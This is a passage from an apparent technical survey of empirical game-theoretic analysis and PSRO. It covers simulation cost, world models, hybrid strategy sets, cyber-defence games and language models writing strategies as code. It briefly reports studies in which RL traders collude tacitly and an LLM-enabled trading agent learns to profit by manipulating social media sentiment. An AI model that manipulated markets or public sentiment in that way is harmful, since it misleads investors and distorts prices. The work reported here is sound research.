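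In this invented example, 16 traders use a heuristic and earn 100 each. A trader who switches to a learned strategy always earns 1 more but reduces every other trader's earnings by 5. When everyone uses the heuristic, regret is therefore only 1, or 1 per cent of earnings. Because switching always pays, all 16 use the learned strategy in equilibrium. Each then earns 100 + 1 − 15 × 5 = 26, so welfare is 74 per cent lower than when everyone used the heuristic, despite the low regret.

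Wright and Wellman tested one deviating trader at a time, which can't reveal an effect like this. An analyst can check for it by adding the learned strategy to the set, solving the game again and comparing prices and welfare. Even then, the full game may have several equilibria with different prices, and finding low regret in one doesn't show what happens in the others.

Interactions between learners can change a market. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated a market in which several well-informed speculators all trade using reinforcement learning. Without agreeing or communicating, the speculators sustained profits above the competitive level, and prices became less efficient. Training one learner against fixed heuristics could not have revealed this collusion.

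In other cases, the heuristics have correctly shown the direction of an effect. Rauterberg, Shearer and Wellman (2019), in *An Agent-Based Model of Financial Benchmark Manipulation*, studied a trader who moves market prices to influence a financial benchmark because it holds outside contracts tied to that benchmark. With only Zero Intelligence strategies available, the manipulator lost money in the market but gained much more on its contracts. The traders' combined surplus from the market fell. Their total surplus rose once the contracts were included, but outsiders holding the opposite contracts would lose.

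*Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* (Shearer and Rauterberg, 2022) added manipulators trained by deep reinforcement learning and reported the same pattern. Heuristics would therefore have been enough to identify who gains and who loses. But the ordinary traders used Zero Intelligence strategies in both studies, so the agreement shows only that the pattern does not depend on how the manipulator trades. The pattern might change if the other traders learned to detect the manipulation.

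The acceptable level of regret also depends on the size of the effect under study. Regret and surplus measure different things, but if traders could gain 1 per cent by changing strategy, a difference in surplus of less than 1 per cent may disappear when they do. In the spoofing study, the lower estimate of the value of order-book information was below 1 per cent.

### When simple rules describe people better

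Treating a strategy outside the set as a flaw in the model, as we have so far, makes sense if real participants would find that strategy. If they use simple rules, an equilibrium of those rules may predict their behaviour better than an equilibrium of the full game, which assumes that everyone has found the best available strategy. Wellman and colleagues allow for this in their survey by describing the aim as working out what rational agents would do under a concept of rationality that suits the setting, including approximate and bounded ones.

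Regret is still useful in such a model because it measures the incentive to abandon the simple rules. Suppose a better strategy gains 5 points per trading session and costs the equivalent of 10,000 points to develop. It would take 2,000 sessions to recover that cost, so a large trading firm would build it but an occasional trader would not. The same set of heuristics, with the same measured regret, may therefore suit a market of small investors but be a poor model of one dominated by professional firms.

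Cho's doctoral thesis on cryptocurrency trading provides some evidence that simple rules can reproduce real price data. Cho adjusted a simulator to match the statistical patterns on the exchange Binance after the 2017 boom. A carefully calibrated mix of Zero Intelligence traders, trend followers and traders who bet on reversals reproduced key features of the data.

Rules that match past data may not predict the effect of a change. Yao, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *Reinforcement Learning in Agent-Based Market Simulation* that rule-based simulators often fail to capture how participants respond to outside events or to changes in other participants' behaviour. EGTA partly answers this objection because it lets traders choose new settings after the change, as they did in the spoofing study. But traders can respond only with rules the analyst has included.

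Participants may also have options besides placing orders. *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (2025) trained a trader that could publish social media posts written by a language model. In a simulated market, the trader learned to raise its profit by manipulating the sentiment of its posts. An equilibrium among rules for placing orders could have very low regret against every other way of placing orders and still be easy to exploit through such posts. Training a reinforcement learner that can only place orders would not reveal this weakness, so the analyst has to decide which actions matter before training begins.

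## Reducing the simulation cost of learned strategies

Learned strategies require simulation for both training and evaluation. The learner plays many episodes to find each response, and the analyst then simulates every profile that the new strategy can form with the old ones. Hand-written strategies require simulation only for evaluation. Most ways of saving simulation reduce only one of the two, so their value depends on which uses more.

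### Training episodes and payoff episodes

Suppose every player starts with one hand-written strategy, and nine rounds of PSRO bring each player's set to ten. The players have different roles, so symmetry doesn't reduce the number of profiles, and each profile takes 1,000 episodes to estimate. With $n$ players and $E$ episodes per response, training takes $9nE$ episodes and the payoff table takes $1{,}000 \times 10^n$.

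| Players | Episodes per response | Training | Payoff table | Total, relative to ten hand-written strategies each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | 180,000 | 100,000 | 2.8 times |
| 2 | 1,000,000 | 18,000,000 | 100,000 | 181 times |
| 4 | 10,000 | 360,000 | 10,000,000 | 1.04 times |
| 4 | 1,000,000 | 36,000,000 | 10,000,000 | 4.6 times |

Ten hand-written strategies per player need the same payoff table but no training, so the fourth column gives all the simulation they require. Learning adds only 4 per cent with four players and short training runs, but training takes up almost all the simulation with two players and a million episodes per response, the number Wright and Wellman used.

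The number of episodes needed to estimate payoffs also rises steeply from round to round. In *Simulation-Free PSRO*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) find that, with four players, the tenth strategy alone requires about 3.4 million of these episodes, compared with around 10,000 episodes to train one response.

These counts leave out some computation on both sides. Tuning a heuristic takes simulation, and a large neural network can slow every episode. Running episodes in parallel, which Bighashdel and colleagues recommend in their PSRO survey for both training and payoffs, reduces the elapsed time but not the number of episodes.

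### Training every player on the same data

In ordinary PSRO, all players act and earn rewards in every training episode, but only one learns. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek, 2026) instead records all players following the current equilibrium for a fixed number of episodes, then calculates a response for each player from the same data.

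This divides the number of training episodes by the number of players. In the four-player example with a million episodes per response, training would fall from 36 million episodes to 9 million, which saves 59 per cent of the total. With 10,000 episodes per response, it would save less than 3 per cent, because it doesn't reduce the simulation needed for the payoff table.

A learner that trains only on recorded play can't try an action to see what happens. Suppose the equilibrium strategy in a poker game never bluffs by raising with a weak card. The recording then contains no such bluffs, so the learner can't find out how often the opponent would fold to one. Regret depends on how much a player could gain from deviations like this, so if bluffing is profitable, the analyst may wrongly conclude that the equilibrium is sound.

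Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek tested the method in two poker games, with 100 rounds and training budgets of 10,000 episodes. In Kuhn poker, equilibrium play reaches practically every situation, and shared data worked almost as well as separate training. In Leduc poker, a larger game, exploitability plateaued at a higher level than with PSRO. The researchers then tried several fixes.

| Method in Leduc poker | Training episodes | Result |
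|---|---|---|
| Separate training (PSRO) | 2.0 million | lowest exploitability |
| Shared data from equilibrium play | 1.0 million | stops improving early |
| Same data, but keep to the old strategy where data are scarce | 1.0 million | somewhat better |
| Random exploration, 10% | 1.0 million | moderately better |
| Exploration with the response in training, 50% | 1.0 million | close to PSRO |
| As above, with separate training every tenth round | 1.1 million | about equal to PSRO |

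Keeping to the old strategy is safe but can't reveal a deviation that is missing from the data. It also had an unfair advantage in this test, because the researchers tried every threshold for "scarce" from 0 to 50 in each round and kept the best. Random exploration reaches new situations, but few of them matter, and at rates above 40 per cent it did worse than no exploration. The more successful method mixes the equilibrium with the response currently in training, so the extra data come from situations that a promising deviator would reach.

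Exploration has a side effect, because the opponents explore too. Each learner therefore responds to opponents who differ slightly from the equilibrium. For two-player zero-sum games, the paper gives a bound on the resulting error. If every response is within $\varepsilon$ of the best against the exploring opponents, the final profile has regret of at most

$$\varepsilon + 2R\delta,$$

where $R$ is the range of possible payoffs and $\delta$ is the exploration rate. At the most successful rate, 0.5, the second term equals $R$. No regret can be larger than that, so the bound gives no information.

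Even at low exploration rates, the bound looks too optimistic for games with several moves. In the proof, $\delta$ is the change in the opponent's whole strategy, but the method explores separately at each decision. An opponent who makes five decisions and explores with a 10 per cent chance at each one departs from the equilibrium at least once in 41 per cent of games.

The evidence for the method is therefore experimental. The Leduc results use exact exploitability, but averaged over only three random seeds. In three continuous control tasks, the best version was again comparable to PSRO, but the researchers had to estimate exploitability with trained responses. All the tests had two players or two teams, so they don't show how well the method works with many players, where it would save the most simulation.

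### Doing without the payoff table

PSRO uses the payoff table mainly to choose the next training target. An analyst who can find a target another way doesn't need to fill in the table each round. Liu and colleagues call several such methods "simulation-free", although training still uses the simulator.

One of these methods, which McAleer and co-authors introduced in 2022, adjusts the target during training. A learner trains against a mixture of the strategies in one player's set. Meanwhile, the mixture shifts towards the strategies that do best against the learner:

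$$\sigma(s) = \frac{e^{\eta \hat S(s)}}{\sum_{s'} e^{\eta \hat S(s')}}.$$

$\hat S(s)$ is the average result of strategy $s$ in the last 1,000 episodes that used it, and $\eta$ sets how strongly the mixture reacts to these averages. The process moves towards the mixture that is hardest to exploit, the minimum-regret profile described earlier. *Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles* (2022) also learns its targets from direct play against the responses.

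The estimates get worse as the strategy set grows. If a training run spreads 10,000 episodes evenly over 100 strategies, each strategy gets only 100 episodes. Liu and colleagues therefore keep a window of at most 30 strategies and drop one whenever adding another would exceed the limit.

The training episodes provide a rough payoff table for deciding which strategies to drop. The table is rough because the learner was still changing during those episodes. Suppose its average payoff against an old strategy climbs steadily from −1 to 0.6 during training. The average over the whole run is −0.2, so the table shows a loss to an opponent that the finished strategy beats.

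To choose which strategy to drop, Liu and colleagues solve the rough table, set aside the strategies used in its equilibrium, and repeat with the rest until every strategy belongs to a group. They then drop the least-used strategy in the last group. Dropping the strategy with the lowest average would be risky, since it might be the only one that beats a strong rival. In Leduc poker, dropping strategies at random gave clearly worse results, as did removing the limit on the window.

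The researchers' method took 61 per cent less time than PSRO in Leduc poker, 45 per cent less in two-player Goofspiel and 84 per cent less in three-player Goofspiel. It also had slightly lower exploitability than the best competing method in Leduc poker, and lower exploitability than all the others in two-player Goofspiel. For the three-player game, they compared ratings based on match results, which don't measure regret.

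To compare the methods fairly, Liu and colleagues measured the exploitability of each strategy set's Nash equilibrium. Finding that equilibrium requires the payoffs that their method avoids simulating. The experiments are good evidence that the method finds useful strategies quickly, but an analyst who wants an equilibrium still has to estimate payoffs at the end. With two players and 1,000 episodes per profile, this takes 900,000 episodes if each player has 30 strategies and 10 million if each has 100.

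The window can also discard a strategy that the equilibrium needs. The paper offers a proof that the process converges if it removes only strategies the current equilibrium doesn't use, but rock-paper-scissors is a counterexample. Suppose the window has room for two strategies and holds rock and paper. The equilibrium is paper, so the rule drops rock and adds scissors. Now the equilibrium is scissors, so the rule drops paper and brings back rock, and the process cycles forever. A window of 30 makes this less likely, but nobody knows in advance how many strategies the equilibrium of a market or network game requires.

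An analyst can reduce this risk cheaply by storing the discarded strategies and testing them against the final equilibrium.

### Learning a model of the simulator

When each episode is slow to simulate, a learned substitute for the simulator can save much time. Smith and Wellman (2024), in *Co-Learning Empirical Games & World Models*, train a *world model*, a neural network that predicts every player's next observation and reward from the players' current observations and actions. The model is trained on episodes that PSRO already simulates to find responses and estimate payoffs, so it requires no extra simulation.

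Their method, Dyna-PSRO, runs the first round as usual and then trains the model. From the second round on, each new response learns in three ways:

1. It practises for 10,000 updates entirely inside the model.
2. It continues in the real simulator, with a quarter of its training data still coming from the model.
3. When choosing an action in the real simulator, it uses the model to look one step ahead and compare three options.

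The other players' actual strategies also play inside the model, so the network only has to predict the environment and not how opponents behave.

Smith and Wellman first tested the parts separately in Harvest, a game in which two players pick apples that grow back faster when more apples remain nearby. Given the same amount of real experience, an ordinary learner scored 23.0, one that first practised in the model scored 31.2, and one that also used look-ahead scored 44.1. A learner that used look-ahead without this practice scored only 10.0, probably because it had no experience of judging the model's imperfect predictions.

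The benefit depends heavily on the model's accuracy. With a less accurate model, practice plus look-ahead earned 21.0, no better than ordinary learning. Continuing to mix in data from the model raised that to 33.1.

They then compared the full method with PSRO. Each experience in the table is a sequence of 20 steps in the real game, and regret is the total for both players.

| Game | Dyna-PSRO's regret | Experiences used | PSRO's regret by the end of its run |
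|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest with symbols | 0 | 3.2 million | 5.45 at best |
| Harvest with images | 0.89 | 5.1 million | 2.50 |
| Running With Scissors | 0.0020 | 10.6 million | 0.0035 |

In the first game, PSRO had up to 20 million experiences, about six times as many. The advantage is less certain in the second game, where the confidence intervals overlap. All these regrets, including the zero, are lower bounds because they are calculated using only deviations to strategies that either method found.

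A world model is much less reliable for estimating payoffs. Each prediction becomes the input to the next, so errors build up. If a model makes a mistake in 1 per cent of steps, only 37 per cent of its 100-step episodes will be free of mistakes. *Co-Learning Empirical Games and World Models* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, reports an attempt to fill the Harvest payoff table using a world model. The errors were too large for the table to be useful, so Dyna-PSRO estimates payoffs only in the real simulator.

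Errors in the model can still affect which strategies the learner finds. The model is most accurate in situations that earlier strategies reached, and may be badly wrong about what happens after an unusual deviation. Adding random play to its training data can help. In one comparison, this cut the prediction loss from 3.76 to 1.45, but it also lowered the share of correct predictions from 83 to 68 per cent because much of what a random player sees is irrelevant.

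The same model also helps train every later response, so a mistake in it can bias all of them. Ten failed searches that share a model are therefore not independent, although Wright's confidence bound requires them to be. Real training episodes correct some of these mistakes, but perhaps not those in situations that the model has already led the learner to avoid.

Dyna-PSRO reduces the number of real episodes but adds computation, and Smith and Wellman's models took a lot of computation to run. The method would suit a slow simulator like the supply-chain game better than a market simulator that finishes in milliseconds.

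### Reusing responses to earlier opponents

Standard PSRO trains each new response from scratch, even though each opponent has only added one strategy since the previous round and changed the probabilities of its old ones. *Strategic Knowledge Transfer* (Smith, Anthony and Wellman, 2023) reduces training by reusing what a learner already knows about the old strategies.

One example shows that copying the old responses isn't enough. In it, an opponent uses strategy 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the table gives the player's payoff from three actions.

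| Action | Against strategy 1 | Against strategy 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | −10 | 0 |
| B | −10 | 10 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The best response to strategy 1 is A and the best response to strategy 2 is B, but the best response to the mixture is C. A program that stored only the two responses would never consider C. One that stored the value of every action could average the values and find it. The researchers call this averaging *Q-Mixing*:

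$$Q(s,a \mid \sigma_{-i}) \approx \sum_{\pi} \sigma_{-i}(\pi)\,Q(s,a \mid \pi),$$

where $\pi$ runs over the opponent's strategies. Their *Mixed-Oracles* algorithm uses it in each round of PSRO. The learner trains only against the opponent's newest strategy, and Q-Mixing combines the result with the stored values to produce a response to the whole mixture. Training against one strategy is also easier than training against a mixture, because the opponent's behaviour varies less between episodes.

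The average is exact when the game has a single decision, but it can be wrong in longer games because each stored value assumes that the player knows which strategy it faces. In another of their examples, the opponent has chosen left or right with equal probability, and the player earns 1 for choosing the same side. Before choosing, the player can pay 0.03 to see the opponent's choice. Paying earns 0.97, while guessing earns 0.5 on average.

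Under Q-Mixing, the player doesn't pay, because the method averages values calculated against known opponents. Paying is worth 0.97 and not paying is worth 1, whether the opponent is known to choose left or known to choose right, so the averages are also 0.97 and 1. But not paying is worth only 0.5 when the opponent's choice is unknown. If the current equilibrium earned 0.5, the analyst would miss a gain of 0.47. A trader who could place a small order to test how others react might have a similar opportunity, which Q-Mixing would tend to overlook.

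The stored values may also have been learned in situations that differ from those a combined strategy encounters. In Running With Scissors, a longer version of rock-paper-scissors in which players first collect items, between 69 and 87 per cent of a combined strategy's observations were absent from the stored training data. In this case the networks generalised fairly well, and the combined strategy still outperformed one trained directly against the mixture with the same total training.

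Within PSRO, Mixed-Oracles reached an equilibrium of Running With Scissors after 150 million time steps. Ordinary PSRO took longer, but both reached one within 350 million. In Gathering, another apple-picking game, the regret of Mixed-Oracles fell to about 25, while that of ordinary PSRO ended at about 50. Part of that improvement may have been luck, since Smith and colleagues suggest that errors in the averages helped the algorithm explore.

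A variant called *Mixed-Opponents* averages the action values used by the opponent's strategies to create a single new opponent to train against. This opponent may choose an action that had the second-highest value in every old strategy and that none of them played. After 50 million steps in Gathering, Mixed-Opponents had almost no regret, compared with about 50 for PSRO. In Running With Scissors, it behaved erratically and didn't converge. A response trained against the constructed opponent can be a useful addition to the strategy set, but even if it gains nothing against the actual equilibrium, a response trained against that equilibrium might.

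Unlike Mixed-Oracles, Mixed-Opponents works with more than two players. In a three-player version of Gathering, it matched PSRO's solution in half the time. The researchers limited each profile to three simulations to keep the computation for estimating payoffs manageable, so sampling error may have been large. Neither algorithm reduces the computation needed for these estimates.

### Paying full price for the last test

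Shared data, world models and stored values affect how the analyst finds a strategy, but the analyst still uses the real simulator to measure the strategy's payoff. The main risk is therefore that training with less simulation misses a profitable deviation.

The analyst can therefore use these methods to build the strategy set, then test the final equilibrium by training new responses from scratch in the real simulator, with no shared recording, world model or stored values. After simulation-free PSRO, the analyst must estimate enough payoffs to find the equilibrium before testing it.

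In the four-player example with 10,000 episodes per response, ten fresh runs for each player take 400,000 episodes, 4 per cent of the number used for the payoff table. With a million episodes per response, the same test takes 40 million, nearly as many as the 46 million for the whole original analysis. Most analysts could then do only one or two runs per player. If two independent runs both fail to find a profitable deviation, then under Wright's bound, the chance that a third would find one could still be as high as 78 per cent.

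## Strategy sets that combine hand-written and learned strategies

Many of the strategy sets described so far include both hand-written and learned strategies. The set for Schvartzman and Wellman's double auction began with rules such as ZIP and GD, and the set for Wright's network games began with 58 hand-written settings. Analysts can also combine the two approaches within one strategy, for example by training a learner to decide when to use each of several hand-written rules.

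### Seeding the set

PSRO often starts from a strategy that picks actions at random, so its first learners train against weak opponents. Almost any attack works against a defender who acts at random, for example, and what the attacker learns may be useless against a better defender. Adding hand-written strategies to the starting set gives the first learners stronger opponents.

The seed can also be a program that someone else built. In *An Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of Autonomous Cyber-Defence Agents*, Palmer, Swaby and colleagues (2025) studied two simulators from the CAGE Challenges, a series of public competitions in automated network defence. In CAGE Challenge 4, several defenders each protect one zone of a military network. The researchers started with a published set of defenders that others had trained, and trained attackers against it for five million steps. They then alternated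 between solving the game and training responses for both sides.

| Stage | Defenders' average score |
|---|---|
| Published defenders against the first attackers | −448 |
| Equilibrium after one round | −409 |
| Equilibrium after five rounds | −413 |
| Final equilibrium, after longer attacker training | −412 |

Nearly all the improvement came in the first round. The new defenders blocked traffic to the most valuable zones. The published defenders rarely did this, and they dropped out of the equilibrium. Palmer and colleagues did not repeat the run from a random start, so the experiment doesn't show how much time the seed saved.

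A seed may play well only against the opponents its designers had in mind. The CAGE Challenges rank entries by how they perform against the same rule-based attackers that entrants train against. In CAGE Challenge 2, where one defender protects three subnets, a published defender scored −118 against an attacker trained to beat it, while the final equilibrium mixture scored −22 against that attacker.

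Seed strategies can also influence which strategies the search finds, because the first learners exploit the seeds' weaknesses. An analyst can check for this by repeating the analysis with different seeds and comparing the equilibria.

### Learning over hand-written options

A learner can set a heuristic's parameters or choose among several heuristics during play. Wright and Wellman's Q-learner, for example, chose among ten Zero Intelligence settings. A short list of heuristics makes training easier, but the learner cannot find an action that the list leaves out. The learned strategy is also fairly easy to read, since it only specifies which heuristic to use in each situation.

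In *Solving Large-Scale Pursuit-Evasion Games Using Pre-trained Strategies*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) gave one side of a police chase a set of both hand-written and learned strategies. Several police units pursue a suspect through a road network and always know where the suspect is. The suspect knows only where the units started, and escapes by reaching one of several exits before time runs out.

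A strategy for the suspect is a route, and there are far too many routes to compare. A ten-by-ten grid of junctions has 48,620 shortest routes between opposite corners, not counting longer ones. In the model, the suspect therefore chooses only an exit, and the program samples a route to it. With ten exits, the program can find the suspect's best response by simulating ten options, without any training.

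Because of this restriction, the worst-case payoff that Li and colleagues report for the police reflects only the suspect's best choice of exit. A suspect who favoured a particular back street might do better, and this measure would not show it.

A hand-written rule can also choose part of an action. In CAGE Challenge 2, a defender from Cardiff University learns when to place a decoy service on a machine, and a fixed rule chooses which decoy to use. If each of ten machines could run five decoys, the rule would reduce 50 possible decoy actions to ten.

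### Starting from a trained strategy

For the police, Li and colleagues used a neural network. With six units and up to 13 neighbouring junctions for each, the police can have 4.8 million joint moves at a single step, so training from scratch in every round is slow. Their method has two stages:

1. Before PSRO starts, train one police strategy against many randomly generated mixtures of exits.
2. In each round, copy that strategy and train it briefly, at a lower learning rate, against the suspect's current mixture.

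The first stage takes time, but the police then start with a high payoff and improve on it. On grids of up to 2,500 junctions, this method did better than ordinary PSRO and a specialised competitor. On a grid of 10,000 junctions, neither alternative reached a satisfactory result in the time allowed. That artificial grid was the largest graph tested, and the one real map, from Singapore, had 372 junctions, although the abstract says the method can solve street maps with tens of thousands of junctions.

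Trained strategies can sometimes carry over to a new map without further training. *R2PS* (2025) presents pursuit strategies that work on real street networks they were not trained on. They consistently beat strategies that an existing method trained directly on those networks, although the difference in training method may explain part of the advantage.

Training strategies from a shared starting point can also hide a weakness in an apparent equilibrium. In CAGE Challenge 2, long training runs took Palmer and colleagues about a day per round, so they started each learner from a strategy saved from an earlier long run and cut training from 5 million steps to 1.5 million. Neither side found a significant improvement from round 11 to round 20. They then trained an attacker from scratch for 5 million steps, which raised the attacker's payoff from 27.30 to 93.05. The apparent equilibrium therefore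 had a regret of at least about 66.

Nothing in the ten failed searches had indicated this result. Wright's confidence bound would not have applied to the successful attacker, which had a different starting point and more than three times as much training. The experiment doesn't show which change mattered more.

When the researchers added the new attacker and solved the game again, the attacker's payoff fell to 29.75, only 2.45 above its earlier level. A different mixture of defender strategies was enough to contain the attack, so the defender's strategy set was much better than the earlier equilibrium had suggested.

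Palmer and colleagues also used earlier strategies to give learners quicker feedback. A network defender may suffer a large penalty only when an attacker reaches the most important servers, long after the mistake that let it in. The researchers added a reward based on a *potential* $\Phi(s)$, an estimate of how good situation $s$ is for the learner. They calculated it from the value estimates of earlier strategies, weighted by their equilibrium probabilities, but an analyst could also write it by hand. Moving from $s$ to $s'$ earns an extra

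$$F(s,s') = \tau\big(\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)\big),$$

where $\tau$ sets the size of the reward and $\gamma$ is the discount.

Suppose $\tau$ and $\gamma$ are both 1, and a defender's potential is 0 while the attacker is confined to ordinary users' machines and −10 once it gets further. The defender loses 10 when the attacker breaks through and regains it by evicting the attacker. These gains and losses cancel out, so adding the potential doesn't change the best response, provided the potential is zero when the game ends. With a plain bonus of 10 for every eviction, the defender could increase its total reward by repeatedly letting the attacker in.

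In ten runs from the pre-trained start, defenders with this extra reward scored −29.8 on average, compared with −38.3 without it. For attackers, the difference was small and not significant, and the starting point mattered more. Attackers from the pre-trained start scored between 24 and 25, while two single runs from scratch scored 28.6 and 29.5. An analyst who tested the final defence only against attackers from the pre-trained start would therefore have used weaker attackers than necessary.

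### Several response methods in each round

An analyst rarely knows in advance which training method will find the best response. Palmer and colleagues therefore trained responses with several methods in each round and added them all to the strategy set, a procedure they call *multiple response oracles*. In CAGE Challenge 2, the methods included the Cardiff method and one that represents the network as a graph.

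The final defender mixture contained only graph-based strategies. Most of the Cardiff strategies were *weakly dominated*, meaning another strategy did at least as well against every attacker in the set and better against at least one. The two methods also differed in other ways, so this doesn't show that the hand-written decoy rule caused the result. The researchers had also switched off the part of the Cardiff program that recognised the competition's two standard attackers.

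Adding several strategies at once makes the payoff table grow faster. If a round adds $n$ strategies to a set of $D$ defenders and $m$ to a set of $A$ attackers, the analyst must estimate

$$nA + mD + nm$$

new entries. With 20 strategies on each side, adding one per side requires 41 entries, and adding two per side requires 84. Removing dominated strategies reduces this cost, but Palmer and colleagues warn that a dominated strategy may become useful against a later opponent.

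Generating a player's strategies with several methods strengthens the test of an equilibrium only for that player. In CAGE Challenge 2, the defender's strategies came from two methods, but the attacker's all came from one. The search for attacks that could defeat the final defence was therefore narrower than the search for defences.

### Strategies written as programs

A language model can write strategies as ordinary code, much as a human analyst would, but can produce a new one for every equilibrium. Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Space Response Oracles*, replaced PSRO's reinforcement learner with such a model. Each round has five steps:

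1. Estimate the payoffs between all the programs found so far and solve for an equilibrium.
2. Assemble a prompt with the rules of the game, the required format, and either the opponents' code or a summary of it in words. Ask for a best response.
3. Run the program that the model writes against the equilibrium mixture.
4. In the versions that allow revision, give the model the program's score and ask for a better program.
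5. Add the resulting program to the set.

The researchers ran 20 rounds with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, and compared three versions. The zero-shot version keeps the first program the model writes. *Linear refinement* has the model revise a program that loses to the equilibrium up to ten times, and keeps a revision only if it scores higher. It stops once the program breaks even, so it doesn't search for the largest possible gain. The third uses *AlphaEvolve*, which evolves many programs in parallel. The language model changes the programs, and those that earn more against the equilibrium are more likely to be developed further.

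One test game was 1,000 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against 43 hand-written programs from past competitions. Over that many rounds, players can look for patterns in each other's moves. The other game was 100 hands of Leduc poker against three opponents: a nearly exact equilibrium strategy, a player who always calls, and a player who folds whenever possible. In the table, the worst loss is the loss to whichever of these opponents did best.

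| Method | Rock-paper-scissors: average | Rock-paper-scissors: worst loss | Poker: average | Poker: worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | 50.5 | 25.2 | 49.3 | 4.4 |
| Linear refinement | 159.8 | 37.7 | 43.8 | 9.8 |
| Zero-shot | 130.2 | 66.7 | 40.4 | 19.6 |
| PSRO with a neural network | −108.9 | 423.2 | 13.3 | 58.4 |

The programs easily beat PSRO with a neural network, but that was a weak competitor in rock-paper-scissors. The network lost 109 points per match, while a player choosing every move at random would have broken even on average. Hennes and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which a different kind of learner averaged 164.8 with a worst loss of 16.3, better on both measures than any method in the table.

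The worst loss is also a poor guide to regret, because it covers only a few fixed opponents. In poker, the programs always did worst against the equilibrium strategy, but a program that loses only 4.4 to an equilibrium strategy could still be easy for another opponent to exploit. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who always chooses rock breaks even against an equilibrium strategy but loses every round to a player who always chooses paper. Testing this in poker would require a challenger trained against the final mixture of programs, which the study doesn't include.

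Without information about opponents in the prompt, zero-shot programs for rock-paper-scissors still averaged 135.3, but their worst loss rose to 614.2. Linear refinement had a worst loss of 37.7 when the prompt contained the code of the top five opponents, and 183.2 when it contained only opponents whose equilibrium probability was above a minimum. Hennes and colleagues suggest that the equilibrium often puts most of its weight on the newest program, so the second kind of prompt may produce a reply to that program alone.

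The most successful rock-paper-scissors program combines 32 predictors of the opponent's next move. It weights each prediction by the fifth power of the predictor's recent score, so doubling a predictor's score multiplies its weight by 32. The program averaged 238.3, which would have placed it between second and third in the original competition.

The best poker program estimates what a raise is worth from the opponent's past behaviour. If $f$ is the estimated chance that the opponent folds, $P$ the size of the pot and $V$ the expected value if the opponent calls, the raise is worth

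$$fP + (1-f)V.$$

The program bluffs constantly against a player who always folds, because $f$ approaches 1, but raises only with strong cards against one who always calls, because $f$ approaches 0.

This program has many of the usual limits of hand-written rules. It ignores the chance that the opponent will raise again. After an opponent's raise in the first round, it multiplies the weight on a Jack by 0.1 and the weight on a King by 2, and according to a comment in the code, such numbers need tuning. When the player holds a Queen, the program also wrongly starts by treating a Jack, a Queen and a King as equally likely for the opponent. A Jack and a King are each twice as likely as a Queen, because two Jacks, two Kings and only one Queen remain.

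An analyst can find and correct such mistakes much more easily in code than in a neural network. The comments can be wrong, though. The poker program's opening comment describes a "bravery" parameter that adapts to the opponent, but the code has no such parameter. An analyst should therefore read the code itself, and can test each part by removing it and measuring the change in payoff.

The language model had probably also been trained on published strategies for these games, as Hennes and colleagues acknowledge for rock-paper-scissors. It may be less useful in a new market with no published strategies. The researchers also leave open whether the method would work in games where players observe much more, such as StarCraft. But linear refinement needs at most about 220 programs for a whole 20-round analysis, whereas reinforcement learning can take millions of simulated games.

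### A combined procedure

An analyst can combine these methods in six steps. The example is an invented market with 16 interchangeable traders, where payoffs have a standard deviation of 300 across games. The analyst decides in advance to ignore gains below 5.

1. Seed the set with five heuristics that work in different ways, and tune each one in the simulator. This guards against weak training opponents and against learned strategies that succeed only because the heuristics were badly tuned.

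2. Estimate the payoffs and solve the game from many starting mixtures, which guards against missing an equilibrium. With deviation-preserving reduction to four players, five strategies require 175 profiles. Suppose traders earn 400 in the equilibrium.

3. Challenge the equilibrium with a learner that chooses among the heuristics, a neural network trained from scratch, and a language model that writes programs. In 2,500 test games each, their strategies earn 404, 431 and 418. Using different methods guards against a blind spot shared by every run of one method, and the training from scratch guards against the problem in CAGE Challenge 2.

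4. Test the three strategies again in 90,000 new games each, and add those that succeed. They now earn 401, 426 and 409, with a standard error of 1. The new games guard against lucky scores. The analyst adds the second and third strategies, which requires 413 more profiles, then solves the game again and repeats the challenge. Suppose no new strategy gains 5 this time.

5. Confirm the final equilibrium with fresh simulations of all 16 traders, including a switch by one trader to each of the seven strategies. This guards against sampling error and errors from the player reduction. Then train ten more networks from scratch to guard against a single unlucky training run. Suppose the largest gain within the set is 2 and none of the ten networks gains 5.

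6. Report the search along with the equilibrium. The report should list the seven strategies and describe what the networks could observe, which actions they could take and how long they trained. It should also give Wright's bound for ten failures, which still allows a 26 per cent chance that another such network would gain 5. If none of the learners could hold several orders at once, the report should mention that too. This guards against readers mistaking a failed search for proof that no better strategy exists.
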